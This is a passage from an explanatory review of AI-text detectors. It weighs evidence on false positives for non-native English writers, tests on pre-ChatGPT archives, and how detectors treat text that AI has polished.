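Emi and Spero (2024), the founders of Pangram, published the most detailed vendor test in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They tested the company's detector, a trained classifier, on three collections of essays by people learning English. The TOEFL essays are the 91 from Stanford, ELLIPSE holds essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and ICNALE holds essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. The fourth column below gives the highest true rate reasonably consistent with each count, at 95% confidence.

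| Collection | Human essays | False flags | True FPR could be as high as | Kept out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 91 | 0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| ELLIPSE | 3,907 | 0 | 0.08% | Not stated |
| ICNALE | 5,600 | about 5 (0.09%) | 0.19% | Not stated |

Pangram's zero false positives on the TOEFL essays get the most attention, but 91 essays are too few to distinguish a detector that almost never wrongly flags such writers from one that wrongly flags 3% of them. The two larger collections are much more informative, provided Pangram was not trained on them. Emi and Spero say that they held out the TOEFL essays, but do not say the same of the other two collections. Their pool of possible training texts included 165,000 by learners of English, and they credit the composition of the training set for the TOEFL result.

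That pool matters because of how Pangram trains its detector. Pangram first trains it on a sample of human and AI texts, then runs it over the rest of the human pool and collects the texts it wrongly flags. A language model writes a counterpart to each one, on the same topic and of similar length. Pangram adds both texts to the training set and trains again. If the detector wrongly flags learners' essays in an early round, the next round includes more of them, labelled as human. On learners' texts that Pangram had set aside for checking, the false positive rate fell from 1.44% to 0.01%. On other student writing, it ended at 0.04%.

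Training on learners' essays is a good way to reduce false positives for learners. Emi and Spero's experiment with emails gives some idea of how well the benefit carries over to people whose writing the developers did not collect. When they left all email out of the training data, the detector had a false positive rate of 0.8% on messages from the energy company Enron, which is low but about nine times the rate on ICNALE. After they added most of those messages to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 that they had set aside.

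GPTZero also updated its detector and published a reply in October 2023 titled "ESL Bias in AI Detection is an Outdated Narrative" (ESL stands for English as a second language). Emi and Spero, who compete with GPTZero, put the updated tool's false positive rate on the TOEFL essays at 7.7% (seven essays), or 1.1% (one essay) if its label "Possible AI Content" does not count as a flag. The outcome for the other six students would depend on how a teacher interpreted that label.

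Vendor tests call for some caution even when the numbers are accurate, because companies choose which results to publish. The Stanford essays have also been public since 2023, so developers can check new versions against them until the result looks good. Still, the drop in false positives from 61% to between 0% and 8% is too large to dismiss as selective reporting. At least some newer tools no longer treat plain English as a sign of AI. Independent evidence has to come from other collections of writing, and the larger independent tests use admissions essays and manuscripts sent to an editing service before ChatGPT.

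### Later comparisons by group

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, compared more closely matched groups of native and non-native authors. The test used 72 abstracts published by 2021 in nine academic journals, with equal numbers from each group in every journal. Pratama ran them through GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT (an online service that shares its name with an academic detection method). Any abstract that a tool did not classify as human counted as a false positive.

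| False positives | Native (36 abstracts) | Non-native (36 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0 | 0 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 | 5 |
| DetectGPT | 10 | 13 |
| At least one tool | 16 | 16 |
| At least two tools | 1 | 2 |

Results varied widely by tool but hardly at all between native and non-native authors. ZeroGPT did worse on native authors and DetectGPT on non-native ones, but only by two or three abstracts each, which is well within chance. GPTZero wrongly flagged nobody in this sample, while DetectGPT wrongly flagged almost a third of the authors.

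Subject made more difference than language. At least one tool flagged 15 of the 24 abstracts from interdisciplinary journals, which all dealt with education and technology, compared with 6 of the 24 from social science. Writers in a field with a standard way of summarising an experiment may be falsely flagged as the TOEFL writers were, whatever their first language. The sample is too small to establish a difference between fields, but the possibility is worth testing further.

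The test could easily have missed a real gap between native and non-native authors. If a detector flagged 15% of one group and 40% of the other, a comparison of 36 authors from each group would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in ten. GPTZero produced no false positives among the 36 non-native authors, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 8%.

Pratama also had to infer who was a native speaker from the country of each author's institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise a similar choice in another study because many researchers at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. Such mistakes make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the "native" group were non-native, for instance, the measured gap would be a quarter smaller than the true one. Authors who publish in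 these journals also write well or have editors, so they are unlikely to have the trouble that TOEFL candidates had.

A gap did appear when Pratama had two AI models polish the abstracts for clarity. GPTZero gave the polished abstracts an average score of 31% for native authors and 45% for non-native authors. It rated 8 of 72 abstracts by native authors as entirely AI-written, compared with 18 of 72 by non-native authors. Pratama calls this a clear bias, but the evidence is weaker than that because each author's abstract appears twice, once for each AI model, and the statistical test treats the two versions as unrelated. The p-value of 0.036 would also not be significant by the usual standard after correcting for the three tools tested. The other two detectors showed no significant gap. Because an AI had revised the wording, it is also debatable which flags on the polished abstracts were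 errors.

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) is a much larger comparison that covers proficiency in English. It used 5,138 essays from the ICNALE collection by 2,569 writers, who all answered the same two questions, on banning smoking in restaurants and on part-time jobs. Li and Wan had 12 language models write counterparts while imitating writers of the same sex, field of study and level of English. They then ran ten detector configurations on both the human and generated essays, with thresholds intended to give a false positive rate of 5%. Proficiency had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of all ten. Whether English was a native, second or foreign language had a significant effect for nine, field of study for five, and sex for none.

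These accuracy figures depend mostly on how much AI text a detector catches, because there were 12 AI essays for every human essay. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an accuracy of 95%, but so would one with a detection rate of 98.75% and a false positive rate of 50%. Detectors with similar accuracy could therefore differ tenfold in their false positive rates, so the figures don't confirm the Stanford result.

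The differences also varied in direction. Binoculars was about 95% accurate for learners and 90% for native speakers, most likely because it missed more of the AI essays that imitated native speakers, though false positives may have contributed. As learners' English improved, the accuracy of one detector built for GPT-2 fell from 65% to 56%, while the accuracy of the academic method DetectGPT rose from 79% to 83%. There were only 73 native speakers. They form their own category in both the proficiency and language-background variables, so the analysis cannot separate the two for them.

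BAID, a benchmark from December 2025, raises a similar problem of interpretation. It compares four open-source detectors across groups defined by traits such as age, school grade and dialect, and reports low recall for text from under-represented groups. This doesn't by itself show that honest writers in those groups face more accusations. Recall is the share of the "positive" class that a tool labels correctly. If human text is the positive class, 60% recall for a dialect means the detector wrongly flags 40% of the human text in it. But the positive class is usually AI text, in which case the detector misses 40% of the AI text in that dialect. If a group's writing gets lower AI-likelihood scores overall, the detector would miss more of its AI text but also flag less of its human text, so honest writers in that group might be less likely than others to be falsely accused.

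False positive rates by group are available for one trait other than language, autism. In a comparison of Reddit users, a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of texts by people who were likely autistic and 1.5% of texts by others. Differences in length do not explain the gap, since the rates for texts of equal length were 1.7% and 1.2%. That is five extra false flags per 1,000 texts, a much smaller gap than in the Stanford result, but it would still mean about 1.4 times the risk for likely-autistic writers. One detector that predates ChatGPT by three years is a weak basis for predicting what current ones do. The true gap may be larger if some writers were in the wrong group.

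### From error rates to accusations

A controlled test measures one version of a tool at one threshold on one kind of writing, but it can be decisive within those limits. Regardless of objections to its sample size, the Stanford test showed that seven detectors on sale or freely available in March 2023 were unfit to judge TOEFL essays.

Differences in false positive rates between groups of writers are harder to detect in good detectors because their errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 0.1% for one group and 0.2% for another, researchers would need about 23,500 human texts from each group. None of the independent tests described above used nearly that many. Even where they found no gap in a good detector, there could still be one large enough to matter to a university screening hundreds of thousands of essays a year.

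Even a perfectly measured false positive rate would not give the number of people accused. That also depends on how many honest texts an institution screens and what its staff do with a flag:

honest writers' texts leading to accusations = texts screened × FPR × share of false flags that staff pursue

Suppose a detector flags 3% of honest essays by second-language students and 1% of those by native speakers. Teachers who expect simple wording from second-language students might pursue only a tenth of the flags on their essays, but half of the flags on native speakers' essays. They would then accuse three second-language students and five native speakers per 1,000 honest essays from each group. Teachers who already distrust foreign students could instead make the gap in accusations far wider than the gap in flags. Testing the software cannot show which of these happens.

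The number of false flags depends as much on how many texts are screened as on the detector's false positive rate. At the rate Pangram reports for ICNALE, two million honest essays would produce about 1,800 false flags. The much worse detectors of 2023 produced none at schools that didn't use them. Emi and Spero cite Vanderbilt University's announcement in August 2023 that it was disabling Turnitin's detector, after which Turnitin's false positive rate no longer affected how many students Vanderbilt accused.

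## Tests on writing that predates ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Before then, hardly anyone had a program that could write a passable essay, so researchers can run a detector on an archive of older writing and count every flag as a false positive. They don't have to recruit writers or take anyone's word about how a text was written. An archive can also hold thousands of texts from the kind of people an institution screens, which helps researchers measure the error rate of detectors that err only once in several hundred texts.

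Text with an old date may still contain machine writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, discarded some web text labelled as older than 2022 because it came with AI-written summaries or looked like machine-translated spam. Developers may also have trained their detectors on the public part of an archive, which would make the tools look more accurate than they are. And a test on human writing alone can't measure how much AI text a detector catches.

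People's own writing may have changed since 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any research abstract from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the newer authors surely used AI, and others may have picked up its phrasing from what they read, so nobody can say how many of those flags are wrong. A false positive rate measured on writing from before ChatGPT therefore applies to people who still write that way.

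### Five essays per applicant

Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated the applications from 2020 to 2022 as free of AI. These essays were private, so the detector companies are unlikely to have trained on them.

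The table shows the lowest and highest false positive rates (FPRs) in the three older years, under different rules for what counts as a flag.

| What counts as a flag | FPR per essay | FPR per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
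| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the strictest rule for each tool, the average false positive rate per applicant was 0.8% for GPTZero and 0.3% for Pangram. The programme banned any use of generative AI from 2023, so an admissions officer enforcing the ban might well have counted "mixed" as a violation. At Pangram's 2022 rate, counting "mixed" this way would have wrongly flagged almost one in eight honest applicants. The true rate may be slightly lower, since a few applicants that year could have used an earlier language model or had access to ChatGPT for a day.

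Pangram labelled 1.4% of the 2020 essays "AI" or "mixed". With five essays per applicant and independent errors, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was close to that, at 6.3%, so the false flags were spread across many applicants rather than concentrated among a few whose style resembles AI. At least four in five of the wrongly flagged applicants had only one flagged essay, so an office that acted only on two or more flags would have spared most of them.

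Isley and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores, but the footnote gives no rates by group. A gap as large as the one in the 2023 Stanford test would have been clear, but they could have missed a smaller one. Their standard errors imply roughly 4,000 applicants in the three older years, of whom GPTZero wrongly flagged about 30 and Pangram about 12. If half of the applicants were international and GPTZero's false positive rate was twice as high for them as for the others, a significance test would miss the difference about half the time.

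Before screening the essays, the researchers also used a language model to remove headers and the wording of the essay questions. This changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays across all six years, including 865 that went from AI to another label. Some of those 865 may have been written by AI, but an office that uploaded its files without this cleaning would have seen more flags for reasons unrelated to the applicants' own sentences.

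### AI use and the admission penalty

The share of applicants with at least one essay that GPTZero confidently labelled "AI" rose after 2022, to 21.8% in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. The 2025 share was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones.

If the false positive rate per applicant was still 0.8% in both groups, at most one in 280 flagged international applicants was honest, compared with at most one in 78 flagged domestic applicants. The difference comes entirely from the groups' base rates.

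The programme did not use a detector on any essays when choosing whom to admit. Isley and colleagues nevertheless estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, after adjusting for nearly 400 characteristics. The average AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. Comparing essays of similar quality raises the estimate to about 6 points, because AI had improved the writing. Unrecorded differences between applicants could explain part of either figure.

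Any such penalty must have come from human readers. To test how well readers recognise AI writing, the researchers gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. The officers' AUROC was 0.70. About a third of the essays they judged more likely AI than human were ones GPTZero had not labelled AI.

The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality. An AI label from GPTZero made no detectable difference to the mark. The experiment can't rule out that the officers suspected essays because they were weak. But if suspicion itself lowers marks, an honest applicant whose writing sounds like a chatbot's is marked down just like one who used a chatbot. That applicant never learns of the suspicion and has no flag to appeal.

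### Manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues drew their texts from Wordvice, a company that sells human editing and employs one of the three authors. The archive pairs 135,389 texts written by non-native English writers from 2018 to 2025 with versions edited by native speakers. 104,752 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022. Just over half of the full archive came from academic editing orders and more than a third from people applying for admission, so the results cover more than research papers. Wordvice let its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but forbade AI rewriting.

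Both versions in a pair have the same author and content, so a change in a detector's score must come from the editing. The table shows results for seven of the 13 detectors on the older pairs.

| Detector | Family | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | token statistics | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
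| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A second set of rates in the paper, for the same years, differs for some detectors. For instance, RADAR flags 88.3% of the originals in that set, but the overall pattern is the same.

Some of the extreme rates come from the threshold. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything at 0.5 or above, a threshold the detector's developers might not recommend. Under their conversion for log-likelihood, a text passed as human only if its perplexity exceeded about 150. The average score in the archive corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, so this method flagged nearly every manuscript. RoBERTa, RADAR and MAGE produce probabilities, which needed no conversion, so the choice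 of scale doesn't explain their errors.

The same edits can raise some scores and lower others. For detectors based on token statistics, a likely reason is that editors replace odd wording with expected wording. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), a study of Czech, found that grammar errors made non-native texts harder for a language model to predict. Correcting such errors makes a text more predictable, which these detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. This complicates the 2023 explanation, because simple words lower perplexity but mistakes raise it, so the net effect depends on the writer.

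Trained classifiers can detect other differences. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of the texts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

MAGE was more than twice as likely to flag an honest author's unedited work as the work of one who had paid Wordvice to edit it. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ were more likely to flag the edited work. Most authors don't know which tool a journal or university will use, so they can't choose the safer option.

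The archive has no originals by native speakers, so it can't show whether these detectors flag non-native writers more often than native ones. It also has no AI-written texts. MAGE's results raise doubts about what the scores measure. It flagged 21.9% of the originals from before ChatGPT but only 10.1% of those from 2023 to 2025, when more authors must have been using AI. The mix of orders may have changed, but a tool that mainly responded to AI writing should have flagged a larger share of the later originals.

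### Web pages from before 2022

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues measured false positives on pages from 30 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from 2019 to 2021. Their main detectors were Binoculars and a publicly downloadable version of Pangram, both with thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on English benchmark texts. On 1.34 million English-only pages, this version of Pangram flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%. On pages that combined English with another language, Pangram flagged 28.5% and Binoculars 2.8%.

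To check whether some of those pages contained early AI text, the researchers ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 older pages. It flagged two, even though they counted its "mixed" label as a flag. Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages that the open version had flagged in the same sample, so the open version's flags were almost certainly errors. Pangram 4's FPR on the sample was 0.01%, and its true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.03%.

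Both of Pangram 4's false positives were on pages with some English. It flagged none of the 4,724 pages in the non-English group, which puts its false positive rate there below about 0.06%. It is less good at catching AI text in other languages, detecting 71% on a benchmark of eight of them, compared with 36% for the open version.

A page can be labeled bilingual because of a menu or footer in a second language, so the 28.5% rate on bilingual pages doesn't by itself show a bias against bilingual people. The errors also clustered within websites, which suggests that the open Pangram was reacting to page templates. Similarly, GPTZero's labels for admissions essays changed when the researchers removed headers.

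Neither of the two main detectors had the lower false positive rate on every kind of page. On English-only pages, the open Pangram wrongly flagged 2.2% of pages from .edu sites and 5.2% from .com sites, while Binoculars flagged 4.9% and 3.0%. Binoculars wrongly flagged more of the shortest pages than Pangram did (6.9% against 3.7%) but fewer of the longest (1.3% against 5.9%). A single rate for either tool would obscure the different risks that a university site and a shop face.

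The two detectors mostly erred on different pages. Among 1.77 million older pages with English, both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 that independent errors would produce. Flagging a page only when both detectors agree would give an FPR of 0.3%. On a benchmark of AI text, the same rule would catch 58%, down from about 72% for each tool alone. Adding a second detector therefore helps much more here than in the 2023 test, where most of the detectors relied on the same language model.

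### Which detectors improved

GPTZero was one of the seven detectors that did badly in the Stanford test, but on the older admissions essays its strictest label was wrong at most 0.3% of the time. Part of the difference comes from who wrote the essays, since applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than many people practising for the TOEFL. The tool itself has also improved, as its later version made far fewer errors on the original TOEFL essays.

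Pangram, which was not in the Stanford test, has low false positive rates on several collections. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from before 2022, though a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 1%. Desai and colleagues, who include Pangram's Bradley Emi, report that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. The other tests had looser ties to the companies. GPTZero gave the admissions researchers free access, and Pangram gave the web researchers credits.

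OpenAI published its detector for GPT-2 text in 2019. It is the RoBERTa model that flagged 93% of the older Wordvice texts, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) lists it among the tools in the Stanford test. The model is a fixed file, so its errors will stay the same until someone retrains it, and anyone can still download it and build a detection website around it.

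The tests on these archives did not include Turnitin, the detector behind the accusation against Orion Newby at Adelphi, so the good results for GPTZero and Pangram don't show how often Turnitin makes errors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that Turnitin's own tests found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. Such texts are below the company's recommended minimum, but a teacher who screens short answers could still expose second-language students to that gap.

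Cost may decide which students are screened with worse tools. Pangram 4.1's standard price is 5 cents per 100 words, so screening 10,000 essays of 500 words would cost $2,500. The open detectors are free apart from the computing. General-purpose language models are now a cheaper alternative to Pangram. Desai and colleagues gave such models a detailed prompt and one text at a time, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of the 9,687 human documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate overall, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

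Accuracy varies widely between models, however. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, flagged 14% of the documents that people had written from their own ideas. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether a student wrote an essay could be using a model as accurate as the best commercial detector, or one that wrongly flags about one in seven human-written essays.

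## Writers who use AI to polish their own text

The low false positive rates on older writing apply to text that no AI has touched, but people now use AI on much of what they write. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, about two-thirds of the writing requests were for work on the user's own text, such as editing or translation. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure to argue that a detector with only two verdicts, human and AI, no longer fits how people write. If a person writes a text and an AI revises its wording, is a flag on that text a false positive?

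### One edit under two rules

Suppose a doctoral student drafts an abstract, asks a chatbot to improve the English, and submits the result, which a detector then flags. If the university bans all use of AI, as the master's programme in public policy did from 2023, the student broke the rule and the flag is correct. The same text with the same score would be a false positive if the university let students use AI on their wording.

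Even under the ban, an "AI-generated" label can mislead a committee into believing that a machine wrote the whole abstract, and the committee may then punish the student for ghostwriting.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by Jonathan Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, measures how often detectors flag AI-polished text. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract and wrote a new one from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then scored every version, with a threshold of 0.50 for a flag.

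| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstract polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The older abstracts give clearer evidence because neither tool flagged any of the 306 originals, so the flags on the polished versions must come from Gemini's rewriting. Flags on the 336 recent originals cannot be counted as false positives, because some of their authors probably used AI. That use may also help explain why the tools flagged more of the polished versions in the recent set.

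A hypothetical conference receives 1,000 abstracts. People wrote 600 of them unaided and 300 with AI polishing, and AI wrote the other 100 from scratch. The table applies Pangram's rates for the older abstracts to show how much the rule matters.

| | All AI banned | AI may revise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent abstracts | 600 | 900 |
| of these, flagged | 0 | 193 |
| Guilty abstracts | 400 | 100 |
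| of these, missed | 110 | 3 |
| All flags | 290 | 290 |
| Wrong share of flags | 0% | 67% |

Under the ban, the tool never flags an author who followed the rule, but it misses more than a quarter of those who broke it. Under the permissive rule, it catches nearly all the authors who broke the rule, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

A higher threshold would not have made the permissive rule workable. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of recent polished abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%. Karr and colleagues did not test thresholds above 0.7, but at least a quarter of the older polished abstracts scored 1.000, the top of the scale, so any threshold low enough to flag any text would flag those abstracts too.

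### How light the edits were

Karr and colleagues understate the editing when they describe the polished versions as light edits that represent the kind of help guidelines allow. Their prompt told Gemini to rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. They acknowledge in an appendix that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence about students who use AI only to correct punctuation.

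Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, asked five language models to edit 300 human texts to varying degrees, starting with "extremely minor", and ran twelve detectors on the results. GLTR, which uses token statistics, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. For several detectors, the amount of editing made little difference. One version of RoBERTa, for example, flagged 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing.

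Among the commercial tools, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts after extremely minor edits by Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model. Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%. But Llama 2 may have changed more than the researchers requested. They discarded edits that strayed too far from the original meaning, which left 744 of about 1,200 for Llama 2, compared with 1,152 for GPT-4o. Across all the detectors, 45% of texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2 were flagged, versus 25% to 32% for the newer models. A student who uses an outdated free model may be more likely to be flagged than a classmate who gets the same help from a better one.

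The rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent originals in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. GPTZero's rates were lower, from 1% in chemistry to 15% in both political science and theology. For the polished versions, Pangram's rate ranged from 70% in computer science to 92% in theology.

Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary. However, they calculated those correlations on originals and AI rewrites together, so the link may partly reflect Gemini's word choices. Neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's ordinary style is unlikely to be the cause. Theologians may have used more AI by 2023, or their prose may have changed. Whatever the cause, if a university allows AI polishing, a theologian who uses it is more likely to be flagged than a chemist who does.

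Programs that disguise AI text removed most flags. People who had a whole abstract generated have a reason to use them, but writers who honestly polished their own text see nothing to hide and so remain exposed to flags. Karr and colleagues go further and conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of sanction than evasion, but they measured only flags, not sanctions.

### Who relies on the help

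Karr and colleagues also warn of extra harm to people learning English, but they did not test any group of multilingual writers. The argument for that harm depends on who uses AI to polish their text.

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly estimation error, so the increases are more informative. The average share rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and by 3.5 in the Netherlands, where English proficiency is much higher.

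After adjustment for other factors, the increase was only about two points larger in the non-English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues classified authors by where they worked, which blurs any difference between native and non-native speakers, and their estimate does not separate polishing from drafting. A 2025 study by Lin and Zhu, cited in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), also found significantly more AI-assisted writing among non-native speakers, and GPTZero's labels suggested the same gap between international and domestic applicants to the master's programme.

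If non-native authors polish their text with AI more often than native authors do, a detector can wrongly flag more of them even when it treats both groups' text the same. Suppose a journal allows polishing, and 40% of its non-native authors use it but only 20% of its native authors do. If a detector flags 64% of polished text from either group and nothing else, it wrongly flags 26% of honest non-native authors and 13% of honest native ones. A test on unedited essays would show no bias in this detector. The gap would be wider if the detector also scored non-native authors' polished text higher, as Pratama's small test suggests GPTZero may.

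A ban on AI also affects writers unevenly. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers outside English-speaking settings often face extra costs for editing and translation. Writers in the Wordvice archive paid a person to improve their English, which a ban on AI allows, but a colleague who can't afford an editor and gets similar help from a chatbot breaks the rule.

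Rules that permit polishing are also hard to apply, because "polishing" has no fixed meaning. *m3BERT* (2026) discloses that its authors used a language model for "language polishing", which included rephrasing sentences as well as correcting grammar. Under a rule that allows language editing, one editor might accept both uses and another only the grammar correction.

### Grading the amount of AI editing

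A professor who allows AI proofreading but not AI essays needs to know how much a machine changed. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, built EditLens to estimate this. They gave language models 303 different editing instructions for human texts and compared each draft with its edited version. Another program turned the two versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, u and v, and the size of the edit was

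distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and the researchers gave fully AI-written texts a score of 1. They trained EditLens to predict the score from the edited version alone, because a teacher rarely has the draft.

At best, this design can predict the average distance over all the drafts that could have led to the submitted text. So two students who hand in the same paragraph get the same score, even if the AI barely changed one student's draft and rewrote the other's.

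The EditLens score still works well on average, and its threshold can be set to suit different rules. EditLens separated human text from text with any AI involvement with 93.8% accuracy at a threshold of 0.039, and fully AI-generated text from everything else with 96.4% accuracy at a threshold of 0.960. The Pangram detector of the time, which gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, was 80.7% and 92.3% accurate on the same tasks. EditLens also ranked edits by the writing assistant Grammarly sensibly, scoring "Fix any mistakes" lowest and requests to summarise or add detail highest.

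In December 2025, Pangram (2025) added this method to its product, with four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Light assistance includes grammar fixes, new phrasing and translation. Moderate assistance includes changes of tone or structure and added detail. By the company's figures, one human-written essay in 700 is labeled lightly AI-assisted and one in 15,000 fully AI-generated. A school that acts on every label except "fully human-written" would have about 25 times the false positive rate of a school that acts only on "fully AI-generated".

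Users can easily lose a detector's grades of AI assistance by reducing them to two categories. Free accounts initially showed lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every passage not labeled "Human Written" as flagged. In its own test of detectors, the research group Epoch AI counts only a clean "AI" verdict as flagged.

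Karr and colleagues' threshold of 0.50 may have had a similar effect. In an example Pangram published for version 3.0, a paragraph that ChatGPT had cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52, and the tool labelled it lightly edited. If version 3.2 used a similar scale, some of the flags in the Notre Dame test fell on abstracts that Pangram would have called lightly assisted.

Pangram's label boundaries have also changed. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company made the "light" label less sensitive a month after introducing it, so an edit that earned the label in December could pass as human in January. Version 3.3 then rescaled the scores, and light assistance now runs from 0.25 to 0.5, according to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). Version 4 followed in July, and *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) says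 it is better at recognising fine-grained edits. The 64% from version 3.2 may therefore be too high for the current product.

Pangram's ratings of translated text can depart from its own definitions. The company lists translation under light assistance, but one peer reviewer for a machine-learning conference, who wrote in Chinese and had GPT translate, reported that Pangram rated two reviews as moderately edited, two as heavily edited and only one as lightly edited. Another reviewer had used language models to smooth the English, and Pangram rated those reviews fully human. The company selected these anecdotes, but under a rule that permits translation, the first reviewer would be the one who had to explain the ratings.

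A single grade also may not show which parts of a text the AI edited. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and treats the total as scope (how much of the text the AI edited) multiplied by intensity (how heavily it edited). A light edit of a whole essay and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can have the same total, though a teacher might allow only the first. The total hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, unlike the scores of several older detectors in the Wordvice test.

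Which rule is easier to enforce depends on the kind of detector. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 14 simple measures of style across 273,420 AI-edited texts. AI-generated text had more varied vocabulary and higher entropy (a more even spread of word frequencies) than human text. In edited text, variety rose only slightly and entropy fell. These measures separated edited from generated text well, which is necessary to enforce a rule that allows AI editing but not AI generation. They were much worse at separating edited from human text, which is necessary to enforce a total ban. Neural detectors did better at this.

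### Is the flag wrong, or the rule?

Defenders of detectors can reply that a flag on polished text is no error, because the tool is meant to detect AI wording and the wording is there. Pangram says that it cannot infer where an idea came from, and that the best way to get a "human" result is not to use AI in writing. Karr and colleagues' own data support this defence, since Pangram separated the older abstracts from their polished versions with an AUROC of 0.98. The mistake is the university's if it permits polishing and then punishes people for traces of it.

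This argument is persuasive for a tool that labels text "AI-assisted" and flags almost no unaided writing. It is weaker for a tool like GLTR, which flags 7% of unaided text, and for any product that labels a moderately edited essay "AI-generated". The vendor chose that misleading label, and a teacher who takes it literally is only relying on what the product displays.

The defence also leaves the student no better off. Where the rules allow polishing, the student has to show that the ideas and the first draft were their own, which the detector cannot establish. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. A student who pasted a draft into a chatbot and saved only the answer may have little evidence besides the explanation.

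## Surveys, accusations and rulings

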